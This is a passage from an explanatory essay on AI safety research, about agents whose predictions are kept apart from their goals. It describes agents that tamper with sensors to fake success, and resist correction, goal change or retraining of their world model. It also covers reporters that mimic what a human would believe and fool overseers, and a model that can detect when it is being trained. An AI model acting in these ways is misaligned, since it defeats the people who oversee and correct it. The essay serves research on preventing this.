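| By its present reward function, allowing for later changes in its own goal | avoids the user and gathers rocks | protect its present goal, even a wrong one |
| By its present reward function, as if its goal will never change | does not avoid the user, and gathers diamonds | nothing that involves the reward function |
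| By its best estimate of the intended goal, using corrections as evidence | visits the user at once, then gathers diamonds | extract more information from the user |
| By the goal the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy | predicts the correction and gathers diamonds | find out more about what that goal would have been |

The agent that evaluates plans as if its goal will never change is the easiest to correct. It doesn't expect a correction to make its plans less successful, so it does nothing to prevent one. For the same reason, it doesn't protect its goal from accidental changes.

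The agents that learn about the goal can plan ahead for a correction, which may make them more careful. But they might also forcefully interrogate the user to get more information. An agent that treats corrections as evidence also needs its designers to specify how users give corrections, because it never observes the intended goal and so can't learn this from data. If that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. The agent that uses the safe policy's goal may ignore a correction that the user would not have made under that policy.

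These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption would fail if other robots could read the hospital robot's goal file and cooperated only with robots that had certain goals. The robot might then have a reason to change its goal to win their help.

### Protecting the inputs and the model

A robot that evaluates plans by its present reward function can still have an incentive to cover the camera lens if that function takes the camera picture as input. Using the same camera for navigation can weaken this incentive, because the robot then needs a clear view. Everitt and colleagues point out that a separate camera for scoring removes this restraint and makes tampering more attractive overall.

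The first of two remedies is a history-based reward function, which receives the full record of actions and observations and so could give no reward to a robot that had taped over the lens. A suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably completes the task, because the function can reward the agent for following that policy. But a designer who knew the policy could program it directly.

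A belief-based reward function, following Hibbard's idea, takes the agent's belief about the state as its input. This removes the incentive to fool the camera if the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is complete and the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. If the function misinterprets some belief states, the agent can score well by entering them.

Defining goals over the agent's world model makes the model part of the scoring process, so changes to the model matter too. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence that a package has arrived as (0.9, 0.1), but after retraining it might represent the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may have an incentive to prevent engineers from retraining its model. Everitt and colleagues again propose that the agent plan as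 though its model will stay the same, which removes any incentive to influence the training.

They conclude that, under their assumptions, an agent can combine these designs so that neither kind of tampering helps it achieve its goal. Dust on the lens or an intruder could still make its inputs wrong, and its training data could still be unrepresentative. Combining the designs also doesn't fix a badly specified goal or prevent side effects such as a blocked fire door.

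### A graphical test for incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a way to look for unwanted incentives before building an agent. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with special nodes for the agent's decisions and for its utility. An arrow into a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides. Other arrows represent causal influence. For the robot scored by a camera, the main paths are:

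- route → package on the ward → camera signal → score
- route → state of the lens → camera signal → score

Here "route" includes the option of covering the lens. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if controlling it is a way to gain utility. To test for one, we let the decision affect that variable as if the agent had decided differently, and keep everything else as it is under the best policy. There is an incentive if the expected utility changes:

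$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U_{X_d} \mid \text{information}\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[U \mid \text{information}\right]$$

Here, $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy and $X_d$ is the value that the variable $X$ would have under decision $d$. The condition must hold for every optimal policy.

The camera-scored robot's best plan is to cover the lens, for a return of 9. If the robot followed the same plan but the lens stayed clear, as it would have if the robot had taken the lift, the camera would register no package and the return would be −1. The robot therefore has an incentive to control the lens. If only the package were where a trip in the lift would have left it, the covered camera would still register a package and the return would still be 9. The robot therefore has no incentive to control the package, although its job is to deliver packages.

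Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone can rule out an incentive. If no directed path leads from the decision through a variable to the utility, no optimal agent has an incentive to control that variable, whatever the probabilities and rewards. If there is such a path, some probabilities and rewards would create an incentive, but the actual ones may not. In the example, the package lies on such a path, but the agent has no incentive to control it.

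The designers can calculate the score from the package's predicted location, so that the lens doesn't affect the score directly. If the robot also uses the camera to navigate, the lens can still affect the score by changing what the robot later observes and does. Because this effect depends on the robot's own decisions, the robot's only incentive to change the lens is to make the camera more informative.

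Everitt and colleagues propose a similar change for a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The system may have an incentive to influence its users' opinions, because some opinions make clicks easier to predict. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences. That model must not include the effect of earlier posts on the users, or the incentive will return.

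The diagrams also show which facts an optimal decision must respond to. Designers would want a robot to respond to its shutdown button, but they would not want a university's grade predictor to respond to an applicant's race. In Everitt and colleagues' example, race affects which school a student attends and the school affects the student's grades, so a predictor that is given the school has an incentive to respond to race. Removing the school from the predictor's inputs removes the incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive exists exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair.

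The test does not measure how strong an incentive is, and it requires the designer to know the causal structure. Designers often know part of it because they chose the objective and the agent's inputs.

### Removing one path with a causal model

Sometimes designers can't remove a variable from the causal path between an agent's actions and its score, because the agent has to work with that variable. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) considers variables that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a person's political beliefs, and calls them delicate. Its method trains the agent on the effect of its actions that does not pass through the delicate variable.

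If $a$ is the proposed action, $\bar{a}$ a default action, $\pi$ the policy for later steps and $Z$ the delicate variable, the agent maximises

$$U_{\pi,\; Z_{\bar{a}},\; a}$$

This is the utility that would result if the agent took action $a$ but the delicate variable developed as it would have after the default action.

In Farquhar and colleagues' example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent evaluates this plan as though the person were still blocking the short path, so the plan achieves nothing. It therefore takes the long path, even though nobody specified a penalty for pushing the person.

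The agent still responds to what has already happened, so if the person falls into the river by accident, it takes the short path. In the hospital, with the lens as the delicate variable, the robot would have no incentive to cover it. But this flexibility becomes a problem if the robot finds the lens already covered. The default would then also be a covered lens, and the robot would earn 10 without delivering anything.

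The objective requires a causal model because it combines two courses of action: the delicate variable behaves as if the agent had acted differently, while everything else responds to what the agent actually did. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step. Designers can calculate them in a simulator whose equations they know. Otherwise, they need further assumptions or approximations, such as holding the delicate variable at its present value.

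Removing the incentive does not ensure that the variable stays unchanged. *The Reasons that Agents Act* proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a directed path from its decision to its utility. Once that path is removed, any remaining effect is a side effect, as when a robot blocks a fire door while clearing its way. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, which holds when unintended influence on the variable is unlikely to do harm.

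Farquhar and colleagues' own experiment violates this condition. They trained small neural networks to recommend articles to simulated users, who became more interested in whatever they saw. The users' preferences were the delicate variable. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences over 2,000 steps but did not stop it. They lost little accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues say that proving a system stable is an open problem.

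The evidence for the other designs is mostly theoretical. Hibbard analysed his examples on paper. Everitt and colleagues drew their conclusions about reward tampering for optimal agents, and they name experiments with practical learning algorithms as an important next step.

### Finding the package in a learned model

All of these designs assume that the goal refers to something in the agent's model. An engineer who writes the model by hand can include a variable called "package on the ward", but the latent state of a Dreamer-style model has no such labels.

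Hibbard's agent starts with specifications, such as a description or pictures of a package, and tries to match them to structures in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps learning. The match may also change as the model improves.

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied what should happen to a goal when the agent replaces its model. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that has no atoms as basic objects, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model. de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

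He proposes translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. A good translation lets each model simulate the other. For example, translating a state from the new model to the old, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give roughly what the new model predicts. The two models' predictions of what the agent will observe should also match. An algorithm searches for the translation that minimises the total disagreement, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

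de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and then discovers that there are five. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. The best translation from ten runs was approximately as follows.

| Position in the new model | Position in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal probability |
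| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

A goal of standing at the right end transfers perfectly. But if the hospital robot's goal was to leave a package at position 2, then in the new model position 2 is worth 1 and position 3 is worth about a half, although a package left there may be at the wrong bed. The translation depends only on the structure of the two models, so we can't use it to determine which bed the nurse meant. De Blanc says the method is ad hoc and not practical for large models.

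*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) extends the difficulty from an agent's old model to the models in people's heads. People care about things they infer rather than observe directly. A nurse wants patients to be comfortable, not just to look comfortable on a monitor. But "comfortable" is a variable in the nurse's model of the world, and a robot's model may not have a matching variable.

Some variables in a person's model may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that uses this person's model will make poor predictions, but if it uses a better model without ghosts, part of the person's goal has no meaning. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables that people care about.

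Observing people's choices is not enough to determine what they value. Wentworth describes an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. People rank worlds with pictures of mass graves low, but those pictures mostly come from the news, so the AI could conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. People may also care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, in which case their behaviour contains no evidence of that concern.

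Wentworth himself expects some concepts to correspond to patterns in the world. Someone who examines one tree learns something about other trees, so any good predictor would benefit from representing trees. The same is probably true of packages, but it is less clear for comfort or dignity.

Another reply is that people already know how to revise their values when a concept turns out to be wrong. An AI could learn how people would want to revise them, instead of applying one fixed translation rule. This could help with ghosts, but the AI would still have to learn what counts as a good revision from people who may disagree.

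A third reply is that a capable AI will understand what people mean by "package". It may well, but the designers also have to connect that understanding to the robot's goal. A robot could know exactly what the nurse meant and still plan to maximise the camera signal, because its training rewarded that.

### Asking the model what it predicts

If designers can't locate the package among the model's latent variables, they could train another network to read those variables and answer questions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this approach with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and a planner searches for actions that lead to videos they like.

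Some of these actions may be too complicated for people to follow. The planner might find a sequence that replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera, and the video would still look fine. Extra cameras would make this harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than the planner can find ways around them.

To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must somehow have represented the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

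The main objection is that two very different reporters would give the same answers during training:

- A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. With a photograph over the hospital camera, it would report that no package had arrived.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. If the person couldn't detect the photograph, it would report that the package had arrived.

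In easy cases, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters always answer correctly and training does not favour the direct translator over the human simulator. If people mislabel even a few examples, training favours the human simulator because it reproduces their mistakes. A planner that relied on a human simulator would again have an incentive to fool the camera.

Latent safety filters have a version of this problem, since a failure classifier trained on people's labels could learn to detect what looks like a spill to a person and miss a spill hidden behind the bag.

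*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. De Blanc addresses the same problem, but with the agent's old model in place of the human's.

The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* discusses proposals to reward reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's internal state changes. The idea is that a human simulator would give the same answer for every situation that looks the same on camera, while a direct translator would distinguish them.

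The Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It works out which situations a person would consider possible given the video, and uses the random numbers to pick one. If a person who saw the ward camera's video would think there was a 95% chance that a package had arrived, the reporter would answer "yes" about 95% of the time. Its answers would change with the predictor's internal state, but they would contain no information about whether a photograph was covering the lens.

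## Which agent designs keep prediction and goals apart, and at what cost?

Finding a goal's meaning inside a finished model is difficult, so several researchers have proposed designs that put prediction and goals in separate components from the start. In some designs, engineers write down the goals before the agent learns anything. In others, people add goals to a finished model. In a third group, the predictor has no goals and only evaluates actions that other systems propose.

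### A planner with fixed costs

Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* describes one such agent. A perception module estimates the current state from observations. An actor proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts the states that would follow, and a cost module scores those states. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total cost, carries out the first action and plans again. Engineers hard-wire the basic costs, and training can't change them. A separate critic learns to estimate the costs that would come after the last predicted state.

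In the hospital, engineers could hard-wire a cost for tilting too far. The world model learns only from prediction, so this cost would not affect what it learned about the corridor. If the engineers later changed the cost, they could keep the world model, but the critic would have to learn the new totals. The structural separation is weaker because LeCun's design includes a configurator, which adjusts both the world model and the costs to suit the current task. The design also handles safety through the costs, so it has the same drawbacks as a penalty in the reward.

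LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now works on world models at AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. In late May 2026, researchers close to LeCun released a theoretical proof about the training target of JEPA, the predictive architecture that recovered engine wear in an earlier example. They also released evidence that current models remain brittle, Tech Times reports. Both results concern the world model rather than the complete agent.

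In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun was asked about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. He said they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes. A planner with a fixed cost function would also do what that function specifies.

### A specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses a requirement in place of a cost function. It combines a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification that mathematically defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies whether the system meets the specification according to the model. The certificate can be a formal proof or a bound on the probability of failure. People need not trust the AI that wrote a plan if a much simpler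 program can check the proof that the plan meets the specification. ARIA, a British research agency, committed £59 million to developing this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as programme director.

For the hospital robot, the specification could limit the chance of a fall to 5% per trip. The verifier would then reject the corridor, where the chance is 20%, and accept the long way, however much the hospital valued fast deliveries. This design separates prediction from goals in structure and in use, but whether it separates them in training depends on how the engineers obtain the world model.

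Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes that the agent should learn the model and check it at the same time:

1. Software converts a specification, such as "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions", into a reward.
2. The agent learns a world model together with a policy that acts on the model's latent states.
3. A model checker, which is a program that works through a model's possible futures, tests whether the policy meets the specification.
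4. The result guides further training or corrects the policy. The checker also issues a certificate that covers both the specification and the accuracy of the model.

Training does not fully separate prediction from reward here, because the agent learns its latent states while it learns to maximise return. The advantage comes when goals change, because Delgrange's "foundation world model" would persist across tasks and people could query it with a new specification instead of training another model. Hospital staff could add the rule "never leave a fire door blocked" and have the software derive a new reward. The hospital's model would already need a variable for a blocked door, since the rule would otherwise refer to nothing in the model.

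Delgrange presents this as a research agenda and reports no experiments. One obstacle is that learning from rules in ordinary temporal logic, the usual language for stating what must hold "always" or "eventually", is intractable in general. Delgrange recommends a variant that discounts the future, with rules that agents can learn from efficiently.

### A predictor that only judges

Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes goals from the predictor altogether. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give the detailed version. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal, and has four main parts:

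- A labelling system separates facts from claims. If a porter writes that the corridor is dry, the system records that the porter wrote this. It records a measurement from a floor sensor as a fact.
- The Predictor takes a statement and estimates the probability that it is true, given all the labelled data.
- The Explainer proposes intermediate statements that bear on the question, much like the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is.
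- The scaffold is ordinary computer code that sends questions to the Predictor and decides what to do with the answers. It includes a guardrail that can withhold an answer or block an action.

Training follows a rule called consequence invariance, which bars the effects of the Predictor's answers from influencing which version of the Predictor training produces. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil and must predict the team's result. The player could predict a defeat and then lose on purpose to make the prediction come true. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of past data, so training does not reward it for changing the world to fit its answers. It can still predict the effects of its answers if asked.

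The guardrail relies on such predictions. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm, so the scaffold returns "noprediction". More precisely, if $H$ is the harm, the scaffold withholds an answer when

$$\log\frac{P(H \mid \text{release})}{1-P(H \mid \text{release})} - \log\frac{P(H \mid \text{withhold})}{1-P(H \mid \text{withhold})} > \alpha$$

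where $\alpha$ is a threshold that people choose. The same test can judge a robot's proposed action. If entering the corridor has a 20% chance of causing a fall and waiting has a 1% chance, the left side is 3.2. For an action that raises some other risk from one in a million to one in ten thousand, it is 4.6. With a single threshold of 4 for every harm, the guardrail would admit the robot to the corridor and block the much less likely accident. The threshold therefore has to depend on the harm.

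As proposed, Scientist AI has all three kinds of separation. The Predictor learns without reward, the goals are in the scaffold's code, and people use the predictions to check other systems.

### The case for trusting the Predictor

Even without a reward for steering the world, training might produce a Predictor with hidden goals by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on this risk:

$$P(\text{dangerous Predictor}) \le C \times R$$

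Possible Predictors are grouped by training loss. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group when the network's initial settings are random, and $C$ limits how much training can increase that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a thousand.

The argument depends on $R$ and $C$ being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is small because a dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that $C$ is small because consequence invariance removes any direct signal favouring such a pattern.

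This reasoning covers only harms that need many coordinated errors. In the hospital, one mistaken estimate of the corridor's risk is enough to make the robot fall, and the theorem explicitly excludes such accidental mistakes. Its standard is the best conclusion anyone could draw from the data, and even that conclusion may miss a hazard.

The labelling system is meant to help with eliciting latent knowledge. People could ask for the probability that "a package has arrived" instead of the probability that a nurse would say so. But nearly all text outside science and mathematics consists of claims, so the Predictor has to learn what the first question means mostly from indirect evidence. Bengio and colleagues assume it can do this, but say the assumption needs testing. They also acknowledge that the network might contain knowledge it can't express in words. So far, they have specified what the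 labelling system must do but haven't given an algorithm for it.

According to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions. The experiment on LawZero's research page tested existing language models, not Scientist AI, and found that models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Some of these disturbances are common in training, so a model might use them to tell whether it is being trained.

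LawZero is now moving from theory to engineering. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and that its immediate goal was a guardrail for existing models. Later that month, it announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate core components. In September, it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*.

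### Goals learned from imagined outcomes

People can also wait until the world model is finished and then teach the agent what they want by judging the model's predictions. Reddy and colleagues introduced one such method, ReQueST, in 2020. It learns a world model from recordings without rewards, generates imagined sequences that would be informative to label, and learns a reward model from a person's labels. The person can label an imagined crash as bad, so training doesn't require a real one.

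*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor called DROPJ, which was tested in a simulated car-racing game. The researchers trained a world model on 600 recorded drives, some of which included mistakes. A user then drove inside the model for about five minutes, deliberately leaving the road at times. The user was shown pairs of clips from these imagined drives and judged whether each clip was safe. If both were safe, the user also chose the better one.

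The answers become labels for a reward model, which predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$p = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the clips' total predicted rewards. When both clips are safe, the better one gets a label of 0.75, which the model fits exactly when the totals differ by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. When only one clip is safe, that clip gets a label of 1, and training keeps pushing the totals further apart. A planner then uses the world model and the reward model to choose the car's actions.

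After 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, the car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences without safety reasons. It slowed down for bends where the others sometimes slid off, but it scored lower than the better of those two alternatives. Its main advantage over ReQueST was a shorter wait for the user. ReQueST needed more than three minutes of computation to generate each 50-step sequence, so with its safest version the user waited about four hours.

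DROPJ was fairly tolerant of poor information, as long as the safety labels were right. With only 25 recorded drives, the world model could barely reproduce bends, yet performance fell only slightly. It also tolerated random answers to 60% of the questions in which both clips were safe. But its safety advantage collapsed when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. Each result comes from only ten test drives, in a game where leaving the road does no damage.

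Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that their reward models prioritise safety. The proof shows that safety labels have a stronger influence during training, but the planner still adds safety and progress into one number, so enough predicted progress could outweigh a moment on the grass. DROPJ separates prediction from goals in training and mostly in structure, but puts safety back into the reward. The reward model also takes the world model's latent states as input, so it can't penalise a hazard that they leave out. A safety filter was given its own encoder for this reason.

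### Correcting the model in words

Sometimes the agent's goal is right but its predictions are wrong. *Language-Guided World Models* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), describes models that simulate an environment from a text description. Several tasks can use the same model, so one correction can change how an agent behaves in all of them. If a nurse tells the hospital robot that cleaners now mop the corridor at three o'clock, the robot could replan its medicine, laundry and meal rounds without new rewards for any of them.

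A false statement would spread in the same way. If someone told the robot that the corridor was always dry, the error would affect every task, including any safety check that used the model. The CHAI team's architecture outperformed a standard Transformer on a benchmark of descriptions that combined familiar elements in new ways, but the team calls this an initial step.

### The price in performance

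An agent trained end to end on reward can use all its capacity to raise its score. Kazantzidis and colleagues compared their methods with DrQ-v2, a model-free agent that learned in the real game from its true reward. DrQ-v2 averaged about 2,800 points, more than any agent that learned goals inside a world model. The best of those agents, which learned from preferences without safety reasons, nearly matched DrQ-v2 in some drives.

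DrQ-v2 also spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning. The other agents spent none, because they made all their mistakes in the model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating prediction from goals, since DrQ-v2 had the exact scoring rule and the others had to infer what a person wanted.

The earlier results from the simulated engine and Dreamer 4 suggest that separating prediction from goals often has only a small downside. Value-equivalent models performed best relative to predictive ones when the network was small, so the downside is likely to be greatest when a robot lacks the computing power to model both its task and everything else that matters.

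Checking also takes time. Scientist AI's scaffold needs at least three estimates before it releases an answer: the answer itself, the risk of releasing it and the risk of withholding it. The delay matters more for a robot that has to act many times a second than for a system that answers research questions.

### Proofs about the wrong world

A verifier can prove only what follows from the world model. Suppose the model's predicted distribution of next states is never more than $\epsilon$ from the true one in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Over $N$ steps,

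$$|P_{\text{real}}(\text{fall}) - P_{\text{model}}(\text{fall})| \le N\epsilon$$

If $\epsilon$ is 0.001 and a trip takes 50 steps, a route with a verified risk of 1% could have a true risk of up to 6%, which is over the hospital's limit. To guarantee that the true risk is within one percentage point of the verified risk, the engineers would need an $\epsilon$ of 0.0002 in every state the robot might reach, including states with hardly any data.

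Delgrange gives an example of how this can fail. A warehouse robot that has trained mainly in one corridor finds a shortcut. Forklifts use the shortcut, but the model predicts that it is safe because none of them appear in its data. Delgrange proposes that the verifier track how reliable the model is in each region and mark the shortcut as uncertified. A stricter approach is to keep every model consistent with the data and approve a change only if it is an improvement in all of them. With no data on the shortcut, some of these models would contain forklifts, so the robot would stay out, but it would also avoid safe shortcuts it had no data on.

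The specification can be wrong too. Even if the robot is proven never to hit anyone, it could still block a fire door. Supporters of verification can reply that staff can at least read a specification and notice that it omits fire doors, whereas they can't read a neural network's weights this way. Such checks work best for physical rules with clear terms, and much less well for something like a patient's dignity.

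### When a predictor becomes an agent

Turning a predictor into an agent takes little code. A program can use the predictor to compute the probability of success under each of a thousand plans, then carry out the one with the highest probability. If success means that the camera registers a package, the program will cover the lens, even though every prediction was accurate.

Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use their Predictor in this way, and they leave the safety of such systems outside their theorem. They reply that the goal would then be in code that people can inspect, and that the guardrail would check each action. This is an advantage over a goal hidden in a network's weights, but searching through plans brings back model exploitation. The theorem relies on dangerous errors being uncoordinated, and a planner can find and combine ordinary mistakes even if the Predictor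 isn't deceptive.

A predictor can also influence events when nobody asks it for a plan. If the hospital publishes a forecast that gloves will run out, wards may hoard them and make the forecast true. A forecast of plentiful gloves might also come true. Because both forecasts could be accurate, Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose between them by explicit criteria, mainly safety. That choice involves a goal, even though the Predictor has none.

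### Better predictions can serve bad goals

A more accurate world model makes an agent easier to check but also better at whatever it is trying to do. A model that predicts where nurses will be helps the robot avoid them, but it would also help a robot trying to cover the lens unobserved. LawZero argues that accuracy and safety reinforce each other in its design, but that argument covers hidden goals in the Predictor, not misuse by people. In the toxin example, the question is dangerous because the Predictor can answer it, and only the scaffold withholds the answer. Someone with a copy of the Predictor could run it without the scaffold.

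A defender of separation could answer that an agent trained end to end may learn the same dangerous knowledge in a form that is harder to inspect. This is a good reason to prefer a separate model to a hidden one of equal ability, but a weaker reason to build a more capable model than would otherwise exist. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

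### Language models without a separate world model

Most of these designs assume that engineers can choose an agent's components. A general agent built on a language model stores both its knowledge of the world and its tendencies to act in one set of weights. The user's instruction is separate text, but Bengio and colleagues argue that training on human writing and on people's approval also teaches goals that no instruction mentions. Nobody knows how to remove a tendency to seek approval from the weights while keeping the knowledge about wet floors.

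LawZero wants developers to train such models differently, by labelling the training text to distinguish facts from claims and replacing reinforcement learning with a form of prediction that treats the user's instruction as an ambiguous clue to what they want. This could produce a different kind of model, but it wouldn't separate prediction from goals in existing models.

For those models, developers can put a second model outside the agent to predict the results of its proposed actions. LawZero plans to build this guardrail first, and it requires no access to the agent's weights. It keeps prediction separate from the agent's goals in use, however the agent is built. But a guardrail that learned from much the same text as the agent may miss the same problems, and in tests in November 2026, language models' predictions were unreliable for safety-critical risks.

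Delgrange suggests another approach, in which the language model writes its world model as a short program in a formal language. A model checker tests the program against the specification and returns counterexamples, which the language model uses to revise the program. For example, if a corridor is blocked, the revised program would lead to a policy that avoids it. People could read this program, correct it and reuse it for other goals. But the language model could still act on something in its weights that the program leaves out, so each action would also need to be checked against the program.
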